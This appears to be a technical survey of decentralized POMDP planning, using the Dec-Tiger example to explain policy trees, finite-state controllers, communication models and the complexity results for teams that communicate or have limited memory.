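# Communication and Finite Memory in Decentralized POMDP Planning

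## The planning problem and where messages and memory enter it

A decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) is a mathematical model of a team that shares one reward while each member sees only part of the world. *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) gives a typical example in which two robots clear the trash from an office. Either robot can carry a small can alone, but a large can takes both. Each robot knows its own battery level and what its sensors detect nearby, and constant radio contact would overload the office network and waste power. Sensor networks, routers on a shared channel and traffic lights at neighbouring junctions pose the same kind of problem.

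The problem has roots in the 1950s and 1960s, when economists such as Marschak and Radner analysed teams with unequal information. Control theorists later worked on versions that unfold over time. Bernstein and colleagues gave the problem its present form around 2000 and proved that finding the best plan is NEXP-complete, which means it provably needs exponential time in the worst case. Since then, many researchers have either let the agents send each other messages while they act or limited how much of the past the planner or the agents keep.

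### From one agent to a team

The simplest model in the family, the Markov decision process (MDP), has one agent that observes the state exactly. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T, a reward function R and a horizon h. T gives the probability Pr(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, R(s, a) is the reward for that action, and h is the number of decision steps the plan must cover. The next state depends only on the current state and action (the Markov property), so the agent doesn't need to remember earlier states or actions. It can act optimally with a policy that assigns an action to each state at each step.

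In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent cannot observe the state directly. After each action it receives an observation o, and an observation function O gives the probability of each observation in the new state. The agent starts with only a probability distribution b₀ over states. The standard example is the tiger problem, in which an agent stands before two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure, with both arrangements equally likely. Opening the treasure door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1 and identifies the tiger's side with 85% accuracy.

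The agent cannot know the state, but it can work out how likely each state is. That distribution is its belief b, and Bayes' rule updates it after action a and observation o:

b′(s′) = Σₛ b(s) · Pr(s′, o | s, a) / Pr(o | b, a)

The denominator only makes the new probabilities add up to one. Suppose the agent starts at 50–50 and hears the tiger on the left. Its belief in "left" rises to 0.85, but opening the right door would still lose 6.5 on average (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100). A second sound from the left raises the belief to 0.97, and opening the right door would now gain about 6.7 on average. The sequence left, right, left, left also ends at 0.97, because a left and a right cancel out. The agent can therefore discard the sequence and keep only its current belief, which predicts future sounds and rewards just as well as the full record.

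A Dec-POMDP puts several agents into such a world. The usual small example is Dec-Tiger, which *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) introduced by placing two agents in front of the tiger's doors. Notation varies slightly between papers, and the notation below is close to what most of them use.

| Symbol | Meaning | In Dec-Tiger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D | the set of n agents | two agents |
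| S | the states of the world | tiger left, tiger right |
| Aᵢ | the actions of agent i; one action from each agent makes a joint action | listen, open left, open right |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the state and the joint action | no change if both listen; otherwise a fresh 50–50 draw |
| R | the team's single reward, given the state and the joint action | see the next table |
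| Ωᵢ | the observations agent i can receive; one from each agent makes a joint observation | hear left, hear right |
| O | the probability of each joint observation, given the joint action and the new state | if both listen, each hears correctly with probability 0.85, independently; otherwise each hears left or right at random |
| h | the horizon | any chosen number of steps |
| b₀ | the starting distribution over states | 50–50 |

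The team looks for a joint policy, one policy per agent, that maximizes expected total reward over the h steps. Each agent's policy can use only that agent's history, the sequence of its past actions and observations. For tasks without an end, a discount factor γ below 1 shrinks later rewards so that the total stays finite.

| Joint action | Tiger left | Tiger right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| both listen | −2 | −2 |
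| one listens, the other opens left | −101 | +9 |
| one listens, the other opens right | +9 | −101 |
| both open left | −50 | +20 |
| both open right | +20 | −50 |
| they open different doors | −100 | −100 |

The rewards favour agreement. Two agents at the treasure door earn 20 where one earns 9, and even the tiger does only half the damage when they meet it together. Whenever anyone opens a door the problem resets, the tiger goes behind a random door, and the game continues. Nobody announces the reset. An agent that was listening hears a sound as usual and cannot tell that the sound is now meaningless. (The 2003 paper also has a second reward table, in which opening the right door together never costs anything. Later papers generally mean the table above when they report values for Dec-Tiger.)

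### Why a team member needs more than a belief

Suppose agent 1 has listened twice and heard the tiger on the left both times. In the one-agent problem, its belief that the tiger is on the left would be 0.97. In Dec-Tiger, that belief is correct only if agent 2 was also listening. If agent 2 opened a door at the second step, the problem reset, so the second sound was noise and the correct belief is 0.5. Agent 1 has the same history in both cases. Updating the belief with Bayes' rule requires the joint action and the joint observation, and agent 1 has only its own part of each.

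A correct belief about the tiger is not enough for an agent to choose its best action. Suppose agent 1 knows that the tiger is behind the left door with probability 0.97. If agent 2 is about to open the right door, agent 1 should open it too, for an expected reward of 17.9. If agent 2 is about to open the left door, agent 1 should open the left door as well, because that gives an expected reward of −47.9, compared with −97.7 for listening and −100 for opening the right door. An agent therefore has to predict what its teammates will do, which depends on what they have heard.

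Nair and colleagues offer a partial solution. They fix the policies of all agents but one and show that the remaining agent then faces an ordinary POMDP, whose hidden state includes both the side the tiger is on and everything the other agents have heard so far. The agent can keep a belief over this larger state and update it with Bayes' rule. However, the number of possible histories for the other agents grows with every step, and the method requires knowing their policies, which are part of what the planner is trying to find. Oliehoek and Amato conclude that such beliefs are useful for "what-if" reasoning during planning, but that no known summary can in general replace an agent's individual history without risking a suboptimal policy. They mention one exception, a method for merging provably equivalent histories, but it only shortens the list of histories the agent needs.

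The agents can, however, plan together beforehand. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) describes the standard setting, in which one central computation with access to the whole model produces all the policies, and the agents then carry them out separately. During execution, each agent knows only the joint policy and its own history. The two agents in Dec-Tiger can therefore agree in advance that one will only ever open the right door and the other only the left, and each can rely completely on that agreement, but neither can find out what the other has heard during a run. The Dec-POMDP model does not specify who does the planning. *Decentralized Control of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Amato, Chowdhary and colleagues) points out that the model requires only a solution that each agent can execute alone.

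### Policy trees and how many there are

For a finite horizon, one agent's plan is a policy tree, with an action at each node and a branch for each possible observation. This one covers three steps of Dec-Tiger:

```
                         Listen
               hear left /    \ hear right
                        /      \
                  Listen        Listen
                 /      \      /      \
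             left      right  left     right
              /          \    /          \
       Open right     Listen  Listen    Open left
```

A history contains the agent's own actions as well as its observations, but the tree can branch on observations alone because an agent with a deterministic policy can reconstruct its actions from what it has observed. The planner can also ignore stochastic policies without losing value, since every finite-horizon Dec-POMDP has at least one deterministic optimal joint policy.

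The joint policy in which both agents follow this tree is optimal for horizon 3. The two rounds of listening give a total reward of −4. At the third step, each agent opens the treasure door with probability 0.7225, listens with probability 0.255, and opens the tiger's door with probability 0.0225. The two agents' actions are independent given the tiger's side. Weighting the rewards in the reward table by these probabilities gives an expected reward of 9.19 for the last step and 5.19 overall. Both agents open the treasure door about 52% of the time.

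The same arithmetic shows how much reward the team loses when the agents don't communicate. Suppose agent 1 has heard left twice and agent 2 has heard left once and right once. Their combined evidence is three sounds to one for the left, which gives a belief of 0.97 that the tiger is on the left. If both agents opened the right-hand door, the team would earn 17.9 on average. But agent 2's own sounds leave it at 50–50, so it listens while agent 1 opens the door, and the team earns about 5.7 on average. One message from agent 1 would raise the average by about 12 points. At the third step, there is a 38% chance that one agent has two matching sounds and the other has a mixed pair.

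Trying every joint policy to find the best one is feasible only for the shortest horizons. With two observations, a policy tree of horizon h has 1 + 2 + 4 + … = 2^h − 1 nodes. Each node can hold any of three actions, so one agent has 3^(2^h − 1) possible trees, and two agents have 3^(2(2^h − 1)) joint policies.

| Horizon | Nodes per tree | Trees per agent | Joint policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
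| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 | about 2 × 10^14 |
| 6 | 63 | about 10^30 | about 10^60 |

With n agents who each have a actions and o observations, the number of deterministic joint policies over h steps is a raised to the power n(o^h − 1)/(o − 1). *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026) works through the smallest interesting case, in which two actions, two observations and two steps give each agent 2³ = 8 policy trees. The exponent grows much faster with the horizon than with the number of agents. An extra agent multiplies it by (n + 1)/n, while an extra step multiplies it by roughly o, so each step roughly doubles the exponent in Dec-Tiger, which has only two states.

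### Finite-state controllers

A policy tree also doesn't work when the task has no end, because the tree would be infinite and the agent would need infinite memory to track its place in it. The usual substitute is a finite-state controller, a small machine with a fixed number of memory states. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics*, a paper on problems without random transitions, gives a plain definition.

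 In that 2025 paper a controller has a finite set of nodes, a function that assigns an action to each node, a function that picks the next node from the current node and the latest observation, and a start node. Here is a two-node controller for the same agent:

```
          hear right
            +----+
            |    |
            v    |
start --> [ 1: Listen ] ---- hear left ----> [ 2: Open right ]
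                ^                                   |
                +------- hear left or right --------+
```

The agent listens until it hears the tiger on the left once, opens the right door and starts again. This rule is bad because one sound justifies a belief of only 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, and opening the right door while the partner listens is then worth −7.5 on average. The agent should wait until it hears the tiger on the left twice in a row, but it needs a third node to record that it has heard the first sound. According to Oliehoek and Amato, in the best deterministic pair of controllers with at most three nodes each, agent 1 opens the right door after two lefts in a row and agent 2 opens the left door after two rights in a row. With γ = 0.9 this pair is worth −14.12, while listening forever is worth −20.

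There are also far fewer controllers than trees, and their number does not depend on the horizon. With k nodes and a fixed start node, one Dec-Tiger agent has 3^k · k^(2k) deterministic controllers. Two nodes give 144 controllers per agent and 20,736 pairs, while three nodes give 19,683 per agent and about 387 million pairs. However, the best plan may need more nodes than the planner allows.

A controller's nodes hold whatever distinctions the planner found useful, and they do not track a belief. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes that, in the single-agent case, an agent can reach the same belief twice and be in a different memory state each time. Recent papers often call the current memory state the agent state. *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (2025) defines this kind of policy by two functions. One picks an action from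 the memory state, and the other computes the next memory state from the old one, the action and the observation. A policy that uses the whole history also fits this format, with an update that appends each new item to a list.

Definitions of a memory state differ on when the agent uses its latest observation. In the drawing above, the action depends on the node alone (a Moore controller). Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, let the agent choose both its action and its next memory state from the current observation and the previous memory state, which is closer to a Mealy controller. Two memory states can do more in a Mealy controller than in a Moore controller. One can stand for "nothing yet" and the other for "the last sound came from the left", and a second sound from the left then triggers the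 opening directly. The only flaw is that the agent may also count the meaningless sound that follows an opening. Converting a Mealy controller into a Moore controller can multiply the number of nodes by the number of observations, so "three memory states" may allow more in one paper than in another.

### Two limits with one name

The literature uses "memory-bounded" for two different restrictions. One limits the memory of the computer that does the planning. Exact dynamic programming for Dec-POMDPs builds policy trees from the last step backwards. If it discards none, each Dec-Tiger agent has 3 trees after one round, 27 after two, 2,187 after three and more than 14 million after four. Discarding trees that can never be best helps, but usually not enough. Memory-bounded dynamic programming, which Seuken and Zilberstein introduced in 2007, keeps at most a fixed number of trees per agent in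 each round, called MaxTrees. With MaxTrees at 3, each round after the first produces 3 × 3² = 27 candidates per agent and keeps 3 of them, however long the horizon.

The other restriction applies to the agent while it acts. *Optimizing Memory-Bounded Controllers for Decentralized POMDPs* (Amato, Bernstein and Zilberstein, 2012) fixes the number of nodes in each agent's controller and then optimizes the action and transition probabilities. This limits the number of situations an agent can tell apart, regardless of what the planner uses to find the controller.

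Limiting the planner's memory also limits the agent's. If a planner keeps three trees per round, an agent at any step is in one of at most three continuations, so it needs to remember only which one, plus the time. This unintended limit is looser than it looks. Over 100 steps the plan amounts to a controller with up to about 300 nodes, whereas a three-node controller uses the same three nodes throughout and has no clock. Good results with a small MaxTrees are therefore not evidence that agents with equally few memory states would do well. Limiting the agent's memory does not guarantee a similar limit on the planner's. Sinha and colleagues note that one known dynamic program finds the optimal controller of a given size but is itself exponential in the size of the problem, so a small controller can take a great deal of computation to find.

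### Signals without messages

Oliehoek and Amato also give a second definition of the Dec-POMDP that shows where each change applies. They separate the environment, which is the tuple above, from the agents. Each agent has a set of internal states, a starting state, a rule for updating the state, a policy, and a set Zᵢ of auxiliary observations, meaning anything that reaches the agent other than through its own sensors. In a Dec-POMDP, Zᵢ is empty and the planner chooses the internal states, the update rule and the policy. Limiting an agent's memory caps the number of internal states, while allowing messages adds them to Zᵢ. If Zᵢ contains everything the other agents observe, without delay or communication cost, the result is a multiagent POMDP (MPOMDP), in which all agents hold the same joint belief and can act like a single agent. The Dec-POMDP-Com of Goldman and Zilberstein lies between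 the Dec-POMDP and the MPOMDP, with a set of messages and a cost for sending each one. In its original form, each agent broadcasts a message after observing and before acting.

Agents with an empty Zᵢ can still pass information through ordinary actions and observations, for example when one makes a mark on a blackboard that another can see. This is implicit communication, and the model gives the mark no meaning. The reader knows the writer's policy, so it can infer from a mark that the writer's history was one for which the policy prescribes marking, and from a missing mark that it was not. In one robot experiment that Oliehoek and Amato describe, a robot found a large box and turned on a red light, and another robot saw the light, switched it off and came to help push.

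Implicit communication in this broad sense occurs whenever one agent's action influences what another observes. A model excludes it entirely only if each agent's local state transitions and observations are independent of what the other agents do. Dec-Tiger allows implicit communication, but the channel is very poor. When one agent opens a door, its partner hears a random sound instead of one that is 85% accurate, but the partner cannot detect this from a single sound, and the sender risks a 101-point penalty. Implicit communication is also why Dec-POMDP agents do not see their rewards. A listening agent that saw +9 instead of the usual −2 would know immediately that its partner had found the treasure, so the reward would act as a free message. If agents can see their rewards, the modeller has to include them in the observations.

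A plan without a message channel may already include a good deal of signalling, so the gain from explicit messages should be measured against the best such plan. In small problems, a planner can compute that plan exactly. In larger ones, it usually finds only an approximate plan, which may miss available signals and so make messages appear more useful than they are. Marking the blackboard also takes a step that the agent could have spent on something else, and an agent with few memory states may forget the observation before it reaches the blackboard.

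## What proofs establish about messages

Two papers from the early 2000s added explicit messages to the team planning problem, and most proofs about communication build on their models. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, define the Dec-POMDP-Com. Written for any number of agents, it is the tuple

⟨D, S, {Aᵢ}, Σ, C_Σ, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, h⟩

The model has ten parts, eight of which come from the Dec-POMDP. The other two are Σ, the alphabet of messages, and C_Σ, the cost of sending each message. Σ always contains a null message, which has zero cost and stands for silence. At every step the agents act, then observe, then send messages, which reach the other agents immediately. An agent's policy has one component for choosing actions and another for choosing messages, and both depend on what the agent has observed and received so far.

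The model leaves open whether the communication cost applies to every message or once to a joint exchange, in which one agent's decision to communicate makes all agents send messages. Goldman and Zilberstein prove their results for joint exchanges that reveal the full state to all agents. This is a case of synchronization, an exchange after which all agents hold the same joint belief (the probability distribution over states given all agents' observations).

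The COM-MTDP (communicative multiagent team decision problem) is the model in Pynadath and Tambe's *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2002). Agents observe, send messages, and then act, so they can communicate before their first action. The reward is the sum of a part for actions and a part for messages, which is never positive, and there is no separate cost function. The model also includes B, the set of memory contents an agent can have. One rule updates the memory after an observation, and another updates it after messages arrive. Pynadath and Tambe assume perfect recall, meaning that agents remember everything they have observed or received. Under this assumption, B is the set of possible histories and adds nothing to the Dec-POMDP-Com.

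Seuken and Zilberstein (2005), in *Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents*, proved that under perfect recall both models are equivalent to the plain Dec-POMDP. Their construction doubles the set of states to alternate between acting and talking phases. Sending a message becomes an ordinary action, and receiving one becomes an ordinary observation. For Dec-Tiger with the messages "left", "right" and silence, this gives four states instead of two, six actions per agent instead of three, and five observations instead of two. The horizon roughly doubles. Any Dec-POMDP planner can therefore plan communication too, but it has to solve a considerably larger problem.

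### What one exchange is worth in Dec-Tiger

In Dec-Tiger with a horizon of two and no messages, the best of the 729 joint policies is for both agents to listen twice, for a value of −2 − 2 = −4. Hearing one sound each is not enough to justify opening a door. If both agents open the door opposite their own sound, they pick different doors 25.5% of the time, and the second step is worth −12.2 on average. If only one agent opens a door, the second step is worth −7.5, as before, while listening again is worth −2.

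Suppose the agents now exchange their sounds after the first listen, without a penalty. If the sounds agree, both agents open the door on the side opposite the sound. If the sounds differ, they cancel out as evidence and both agents listen again.

| Step and case | Probability | Joint action | Reward | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step 1 | 1 | both listen | −2 | −2 |
| Step 2, both heard correctly | 0.85² = 0.7225 | both open the treasure door | +20 | +14.45 |
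| Step 2, both heard wrongly | 0.15² = 0.0225 | both open the tiger's door | −50 | −1.125 |
| Step 2, the sounds differ | 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255 | both listen | −2 | −0.51 |
| Total | | | | 10.815 |

The exchange raises the value from −4 to about 10.8, so the team should be willing to pay up to about 14.8 for it.

Most of that gain comes from letting both agents act on the same sound, rather than from better knowledge of where the tiger is. If only agent 2 sends its sound and both agents then open the door opposite that sound, the second step is worth 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = 9.5, and the whole plan 7.5. Agent 1 should ignore its own sound even when the two sounds conflict, because opening the same door as agent 2 is then worth −15, while listening as agent 2 opens a door is worth −46. This single message gains 11.5 points while leaving the agents' confidence at 0.85, and a reply from agent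 1 adds only 3.3 more.

The null message makes message costs harder to interpret. If every real message costs c, the agents can agree to speak only after hearing "left", so that silence means "right". Each still learns what the other heard, and they send one message on average instead of two. If only agent 2 speaks, and only after "left", the plan is worth 7.5 − c/2, which exceeds −4 whenever c is below 23. The figure of 14.8 is the highest worthwhile cost for an exchange that takes place every time, and a message sent only some of the time can be worth sending at a higher cost.

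### Complexity with and without messages

The proofs concern how the work of planning grows as problems get larger. Complexity theory replaces the task of finding the best joint policy with the yes-or-no question of whether any joint policy reaches a value of at least K. The class P contains the questions that can be answered in polynomial time. NP contains those for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, and PSPACE contains those that can be answered with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. In NEXP, the proposed solution may be exponentially long and the check may take exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. Theorists believe that NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems are easier than NEXP-complete ones but harder than anything in P.

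Pynadath and Tambe worked out the following results for finite horizons.

| | Each agent sees the state | The observations reveal the state only when combined | Even combined, they do not reveal the state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No messages | P-complete | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Messages with a cost | P-complete | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Free messages | P-complete | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |

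The columns correspond to full, joint and partial observability. A Dec-POMDP with joint observability is called a Dec-MDP. With full observability the agents have nothing to tell each other, so the three rows match. They also match when no agent observes anything, and the problem is then NP-complete.

The two hard entries in the top row come from *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* by Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, which assumes a horizon shorter than the number of states. Their proof starts from a tiling puzzle already known to be NEXP-complete. The problem is to decide whether an n × n board can be filled with tiles of given types while obeying rules about which types may sit next to each other. The number n is written in binary, so eleven digits are enough to specify the size of a 1,024 × 1,024 board.

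Bernstein and colleagues turn the puzzle into a planning problem for two agents. Each agent receives the position of a random square, bit by bit, and names a tile for it without knowing the other agent's square. Both agents then repeat their positions so the environment can compute whether the two squares coincide or touch. The environment secretly checks one bit of each repeated position, so an agent that misreports its position risks being caught. The team gets −1 if it breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. To guarantee a score of 0, the agents must agree beforehand on one correct tiling of the board. For the 1,024 × 1,024 board, the run lasts only 44 steps, but the plan must specify a tile for each of more than a million squares.

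At every step of this problem, the two agents' observations together determine the state, but this joint observability doesn't help a silent team. If the agents could talk for free, they would tell each other their squares and need only two tiles that fit together, not a tiling of the whole board.

### Why free messages make planning easier

Free communication turns a Dec-POMDP into an MPOMDP, so the team can plan as a single agent with one joint belief. This is a POMDP problem, which is PSPACE-complete. If the combined observations also reveal the state, it becomes an MDP problem, which is P-complete.

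A single agent can choose its best action in each situation independently of what it would do in others. In a silent team, agent 1 must do the same thing after hearing "left" whatever agent 2 has heard, so one choice affects many situations and the planner can't settle them one at a time. For three steps of Dec-Tiger with free messages, a planner can evaluate every sequence of joint actions and joint observations in about 12,000 evaluations, while the silent version has 4.8 million joint policies. With four steps, there are about 430,000 evaluations and 2 × 10^14 joint policies. With free messages, the planner can also work through the sequences one after another and keep only the current one in memory, which is why a polynomial amount of memory is enough. The amount of computation still grows exponentially with the horizon.

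### Why a price makes planning hard again

The usual argument for the middle row is that a message cost can be so high that no agent ever communicates. Problems with message costs therefore include all the problems without messages and must be at least as hard. Pynadath and Tambe rely on this argument, as do Goldman and Zilberstein. Alone, it leaves open whether planning might be easier when messages cost little.

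Bernstein and colleagues' tiling problem closes that gap, although they don't discuss messages. Its rewards are only 0 and −1, and the question is whether the team can reach 0. If each message subtracts any positive amount from the reward, even a millionth of a point, a team that ever sends one falls below 0. The team can then reach 0 only by staying silent, and only if a correct tiling exists, so deciding whether it can is as hard as it was without messages.

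However, that result concerns the exact optimum. Suppose each message reduces the total reward by c, and the agents follow the plan that would be best without this penalty. With n agents and h steps, they lose at most nhc in penalties. No plan can do better with the penalty than the best plan does without it, so this plan is within nhc of the optimum. For two agents, 100 steps and a penalty of 0.01, that is 2 points. When the penalty is small, all the extra difficulty lies in deciding which messages to omit. When it is large, the guarantee is useless, and the problem is in effect the one without communication.

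The tiling proof is also weaker than it looks for silent teams that would accept a nearly optimal plan. On the 1,024 × 1,024 board, two random squares coincide or touch with a probability of about 5 in a million. Agents that name any tile and repeat their positions correctly therefore lose at most about 0.000005 on average, so a nearly optimal plan for this particular problem is trivial to find.

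In *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems*, Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein (2003) represent a team as a multi-prover interactive protocol, in which a checker questions several provers who can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't talk to each other during the questioning. They show that some of the complexity bounds hold even for approximate solutions. According to Goldman and Zilberstein, this means that approximating the best plan for a Dec-MDP is still in the NEXP range. So in the worst case, a planner for silent teams can't avoid the difficulty by settling for a near-optimal plan.

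### Which messages the agents should send

A planner also has to choose what goes into the messages. Agents could send observations, instructions, promises or summaries. Two theorems show when raw observations are enough.

Pynadath and Tambe's theorem covers free messages under any kind of observability. It assumes that messages arrive instantly and without errors, that agents remember everything, and that an agent can put its whole observation into a message. Under those conditions, no policy does better than one in which every agent always sends its latest observation. The proof compares this with any other way of communicating, including silence or lying, and any policy for acting on the messages. If all agents share everything, each knows all the observations as well as the joint policy, so it can work out which messages the agents would have sent under the other scheme and what each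 would have done next. The team can therefore reproduce the behaviour of any other plan and earn at least as much reward.

Goldman and Zilberstein's theorem allows messages to have a cost, but it needs more assumptions. The agents' observations must jointly reveal the state, sending any message must cost the same, and the agents must communicate by joint exchange. In their running example, two robots on a grid want to meet as soon as possible, and each knows only its own coordinates. Once they exchange coordinates, both know the whole state. The future depends only on the current state, so a longer message would not help them, and a shorter one would cost just as much. Exchanging observations is therefore at least as good as using any other language, and an agent only ever needs to send its latest observation.

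The theorem fails if message costs differ. The robots might then do better to send only one coordinate, or only the distance to an agreed landmark, if those messages cost less. The theorem also compares values, not planning effort. Goldman and Zilberstein suggest that other languages, such as instructions or commitments, might be easier to plan with, though the resulting plans might not be optimal.

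Dec-Tiger does not meet the theorem's conditions, because even the two agents' sounds together don't reveal where the tiger is. In the earlier case, agent 1 has heard left twice and agent 2 has heard one sound from each side, for a joint belief of 0.97. If agent 2's latest sound came from the right and each agent sends only its latest sound, each knows of two sounds from the left and one from the right, for a belief of 0.85. They should instead send everything they have heard since they last communicated. If the communication penalty is the same for messages of any length, Pynadath and Tambe's copying argument shows that this is at least as good as any other message, since agents with the full histories can reproduce whatever a different message would have led them to do. If the penalty grows with message length, neither theorem identifies the best message.

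### Teams whose members barely affect each other

Planning is easier if each agent has its own part of the world. Goldman and Zilberstein divide the state into one component per agent. Transitions are independent if an agent's component changes only in response to that agent's own actions, and observations are independent if what an agent observes depends only on its own component and actions. The two robots on the grid satisfy both conditions as long as they don't push the same obstacles or light up each other's surroundings. The robots still depend on each other through the reward, which depends on whether they meet.

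A Dec-MDP with both kinds of independence is NP-complete. Each agent can determine its own component of the state from its current observation, and its past observations contain nothing further about the other agent, so it needs to know only its current component and the time. On a 10 × 10 grid with 20 steps, a robot's policy is a table with 2,000 entries. If each move can succeed or fail, a policy tree for the robot has about a million nodes.

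The problem stays NP-complete when the agents can exchange observations for a penalty, but the policies get bigger. Each robot must also take into account the joint state that both robots learned at their last exchange. The grid has 10,000 possible joint states, so by Goldman and Zilberstein's count the table grows from 2,000 entries to 20 million. The planner must decide when the robots communicate as well as how they move.

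Planning becomes easy if the rewards separate too, so that improving one agent's reward never harms the team, because each agent can then solve its own MDP and ignore the others. This also works for robots that must reach a single fixed meeting point when every move carries the same penalty. With several possible meeting points, it works only if no robot can gain by changing its destination on the way.

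In *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, Allen and Zilberstein slightly relaxed the independence conditions behind these easy cases and found that the problem became NEXP-complete again in each of the main cases they considered.

- Only the rewards are independent, and the agents can affect each other's transitions and observations.
- The agents are independent except for certain events, such as one agent finishing a job that the other needs before it can start.
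- The agents are independent except that one can remove an option from the other. Their example is two people who otherwise ignore each other but share a rowboat.

With events, the problem is back in NP if the number of dependencies grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Independence without joint observability probably isn't enough to put the problem in NP, though Goldman and Zilberstein left that case open in 2004. Amato and colleagues list a closely related model, the networked distributed POMDP, as NEXP-complete. In that model, agents have independent transitions and observations and share rewards only with their neighbours. It can also include a part of the world that no agent affects, which Goldman and Zilberstein excluded, so the result doesn't strictly settle their question.

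### Worst cases and ordinary problems

A complexity class describes the hardest problems of a given kind. Bernstein and colleagues designed their hard tiling problem so that two agents need an exponentially large shared plan that they can't simplify. A team of robots in a warehouse may never need such a plan. Allen and Zilberstein make the same point about the models they proved hard, since specialized methods had already solved interesting instances in reasonable time. They call average-case difficulty a vital open problem, and they doubt that an "average" planning problem is well defined.

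The results can also make planning look easier than it is. An algorithm for a P-complete problem takes time polynomial in the number of states, which is often enormous. Ten robots on the 10 × 10 grid have 10^20 joint positions. The finite-horizon results don't carry over to tasks without an end, where even the single-agent POMDP is undecidable. No algorithm can solve every instance of it, so free messages can't make the general problem solvable.

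The complexity classes also don't measure reward. Pynadath and Tambe point out that cutting off all the agents' sensors would lower the complexity from NEXP to NP, though the team would presumably do much worse. A designer deciding whether to buy radios needs to know the difference in value, like the 14.8 points in Dec-Tiger, which depends on the particular problem. The table also omits many realistic forms of communication, including delayed messages, the semi-decentralized model (in which agents can talk only at some steps), and partial sharing (some forms of which are tractable).

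## What proofs establish about limited memory

Madani and colleagues proved in 1999 that planning for tasks without an end is undecidable even for a single agent. The result also applies to teams, since a POMDP is a Dec-POMDP with one agent. Oliehoek and Amato add that a finite-state controller can't always represent the best plan, because that plan may need controllers of unbounded size.

When the team discounts later rewards, a planner can compute the optimal value as precisely as needed by extending its horizon. To find out whether any joint policy is worth at least K, it can increase the precision until K lies clearly above or below the optimal value. The problem is undecidable only because K might exactly equal the optimal value, in which case no amount of precision separates them.

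### How far ahead a plan must look

Take a joint policy that is optimal for the first T steps and does anything at all afterwards, and compare it with the best policy for the endless task. Over the first T steps, the truncated plan earns at least as much. After that, in the worst case, it receives the lowest possible reward Rmin at every step while the best policy receives the highest, Rmax. If the first step is step 0, step t then adds γ^t (Rmax − Rmin) to the gap, and adding up all the steps from T onwards gives

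loss ≤ γ^T (Rmax − Rmin) / (1 − γ)

In Dec-Tiger the rewards run from −101 to 20, a range of 121. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 1,210 × 0.9^T, which first falls below 1 at T = 68. Each agent's policy tree for 68 steps has 2^68 − 1 nodes, or about 3 × 10^20. So a finite controller within one point of the optimum exists, but the one constructed in the proof is too large for any computer to store.

(Oliehoek and Amato use the largest absolute reward, 101, instead of the range, which gives 66 steps. That limits how much any one plan can gain or lose after the cut-off, while the gap between two plans can be larger. At 66 steps, the formula above still allows a loss of 1.16.)

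Knowing the problem's rewards improves the bound. The agents can always listen after the cut-off, which loses 2 points per step and never 101, so the worst gap per step falls from 121 to 22 and 52 steps are enough. The tree still has about 4.5 × 10^15 nodes, because the argument gives every possible history its own memory state, even if the agent would never act differently because of it. The bound is also uninformative about short plans. With the original gap of 121, it allows a loss of 882 points for T = 3, in a problem where every joint policy is worth between −1,010 and 200. The pair of three-node controllers described earlier gains about 6 points over listening forever.

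*Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* turns this existence proof into an algorithm. Each round adds a node to an agent's controller for every combination of an action and an assignment of existing nodes to observations, then removes or merges nodes where this loses no value. After enough rounds, the controllers' value is within any chosen error of the optimum from every starting state. If no nodes are removed or merged, a one-node Dec-Tiger controller grows to 4, 52, 8,164 and then about 200 million nodes.

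The stopping rule is another weakness. With one agent, a planner can compare the values from two successive rounds to work out how far it is from the optimum. Nobody has found an equivalent test for teams, so the algorithm has to run a set number of rounds. For Dec-Tiger with an error of 1, it needs 65 rounds, even if it finds an excellent controller in the fifth.

### The best controller of a fixed size

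A planner can instead fix the number of nodes and look for the best controllers of that size. It can quickly evaluate any proposed set of controllers by solving a system of linear equations with one unknown for each combination of a state and the agents' nodes. For two three-node controllers in Dec-Tiger, that is 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 equations. Therefore, for a fixed number of agents, deciding whether any set of deterministic controllers of the given size reaches a value K is in NP.

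Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, credit Mundhenk and colleagues with proving that it is NP-hard to find even a single agent's best reactive policy, meaning one that uses only the latest observation. The problem is at least as hard for a team, because it includes the case where the other members have nothing to do.

Randomized controllers can outperform deterministic ones of the same size, but the complexity of optimizing them is harder to classify. Vlassis (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, showed that the single-agent problem is NP-hard even for a "blind" controller, which ignores its observations and draws every action from the same probability distribution. The single-agent problem is also at least as hard as SQRT-SUM, the problem of deciding whether a sum of square roots is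 below a given number. Two such sums can agree to many digits, and nobody knows whether SQRT-SUM is in NP. The single-agent problem is in PSPACE.

| What the planner looks for | Difficulty |
| --- | --- |
| the exact best plan for an endless task | undecidable |
| a plan within a chosen error, by solving a long enough finite horizon | NEXP-complete |
| the best deterministic controllers of a given size | NP-complete for a fixed number of agents |
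| the best randomized controllers of a given size | NP-hard and SQRT-SUM-hard; in PSPACE for one agent |

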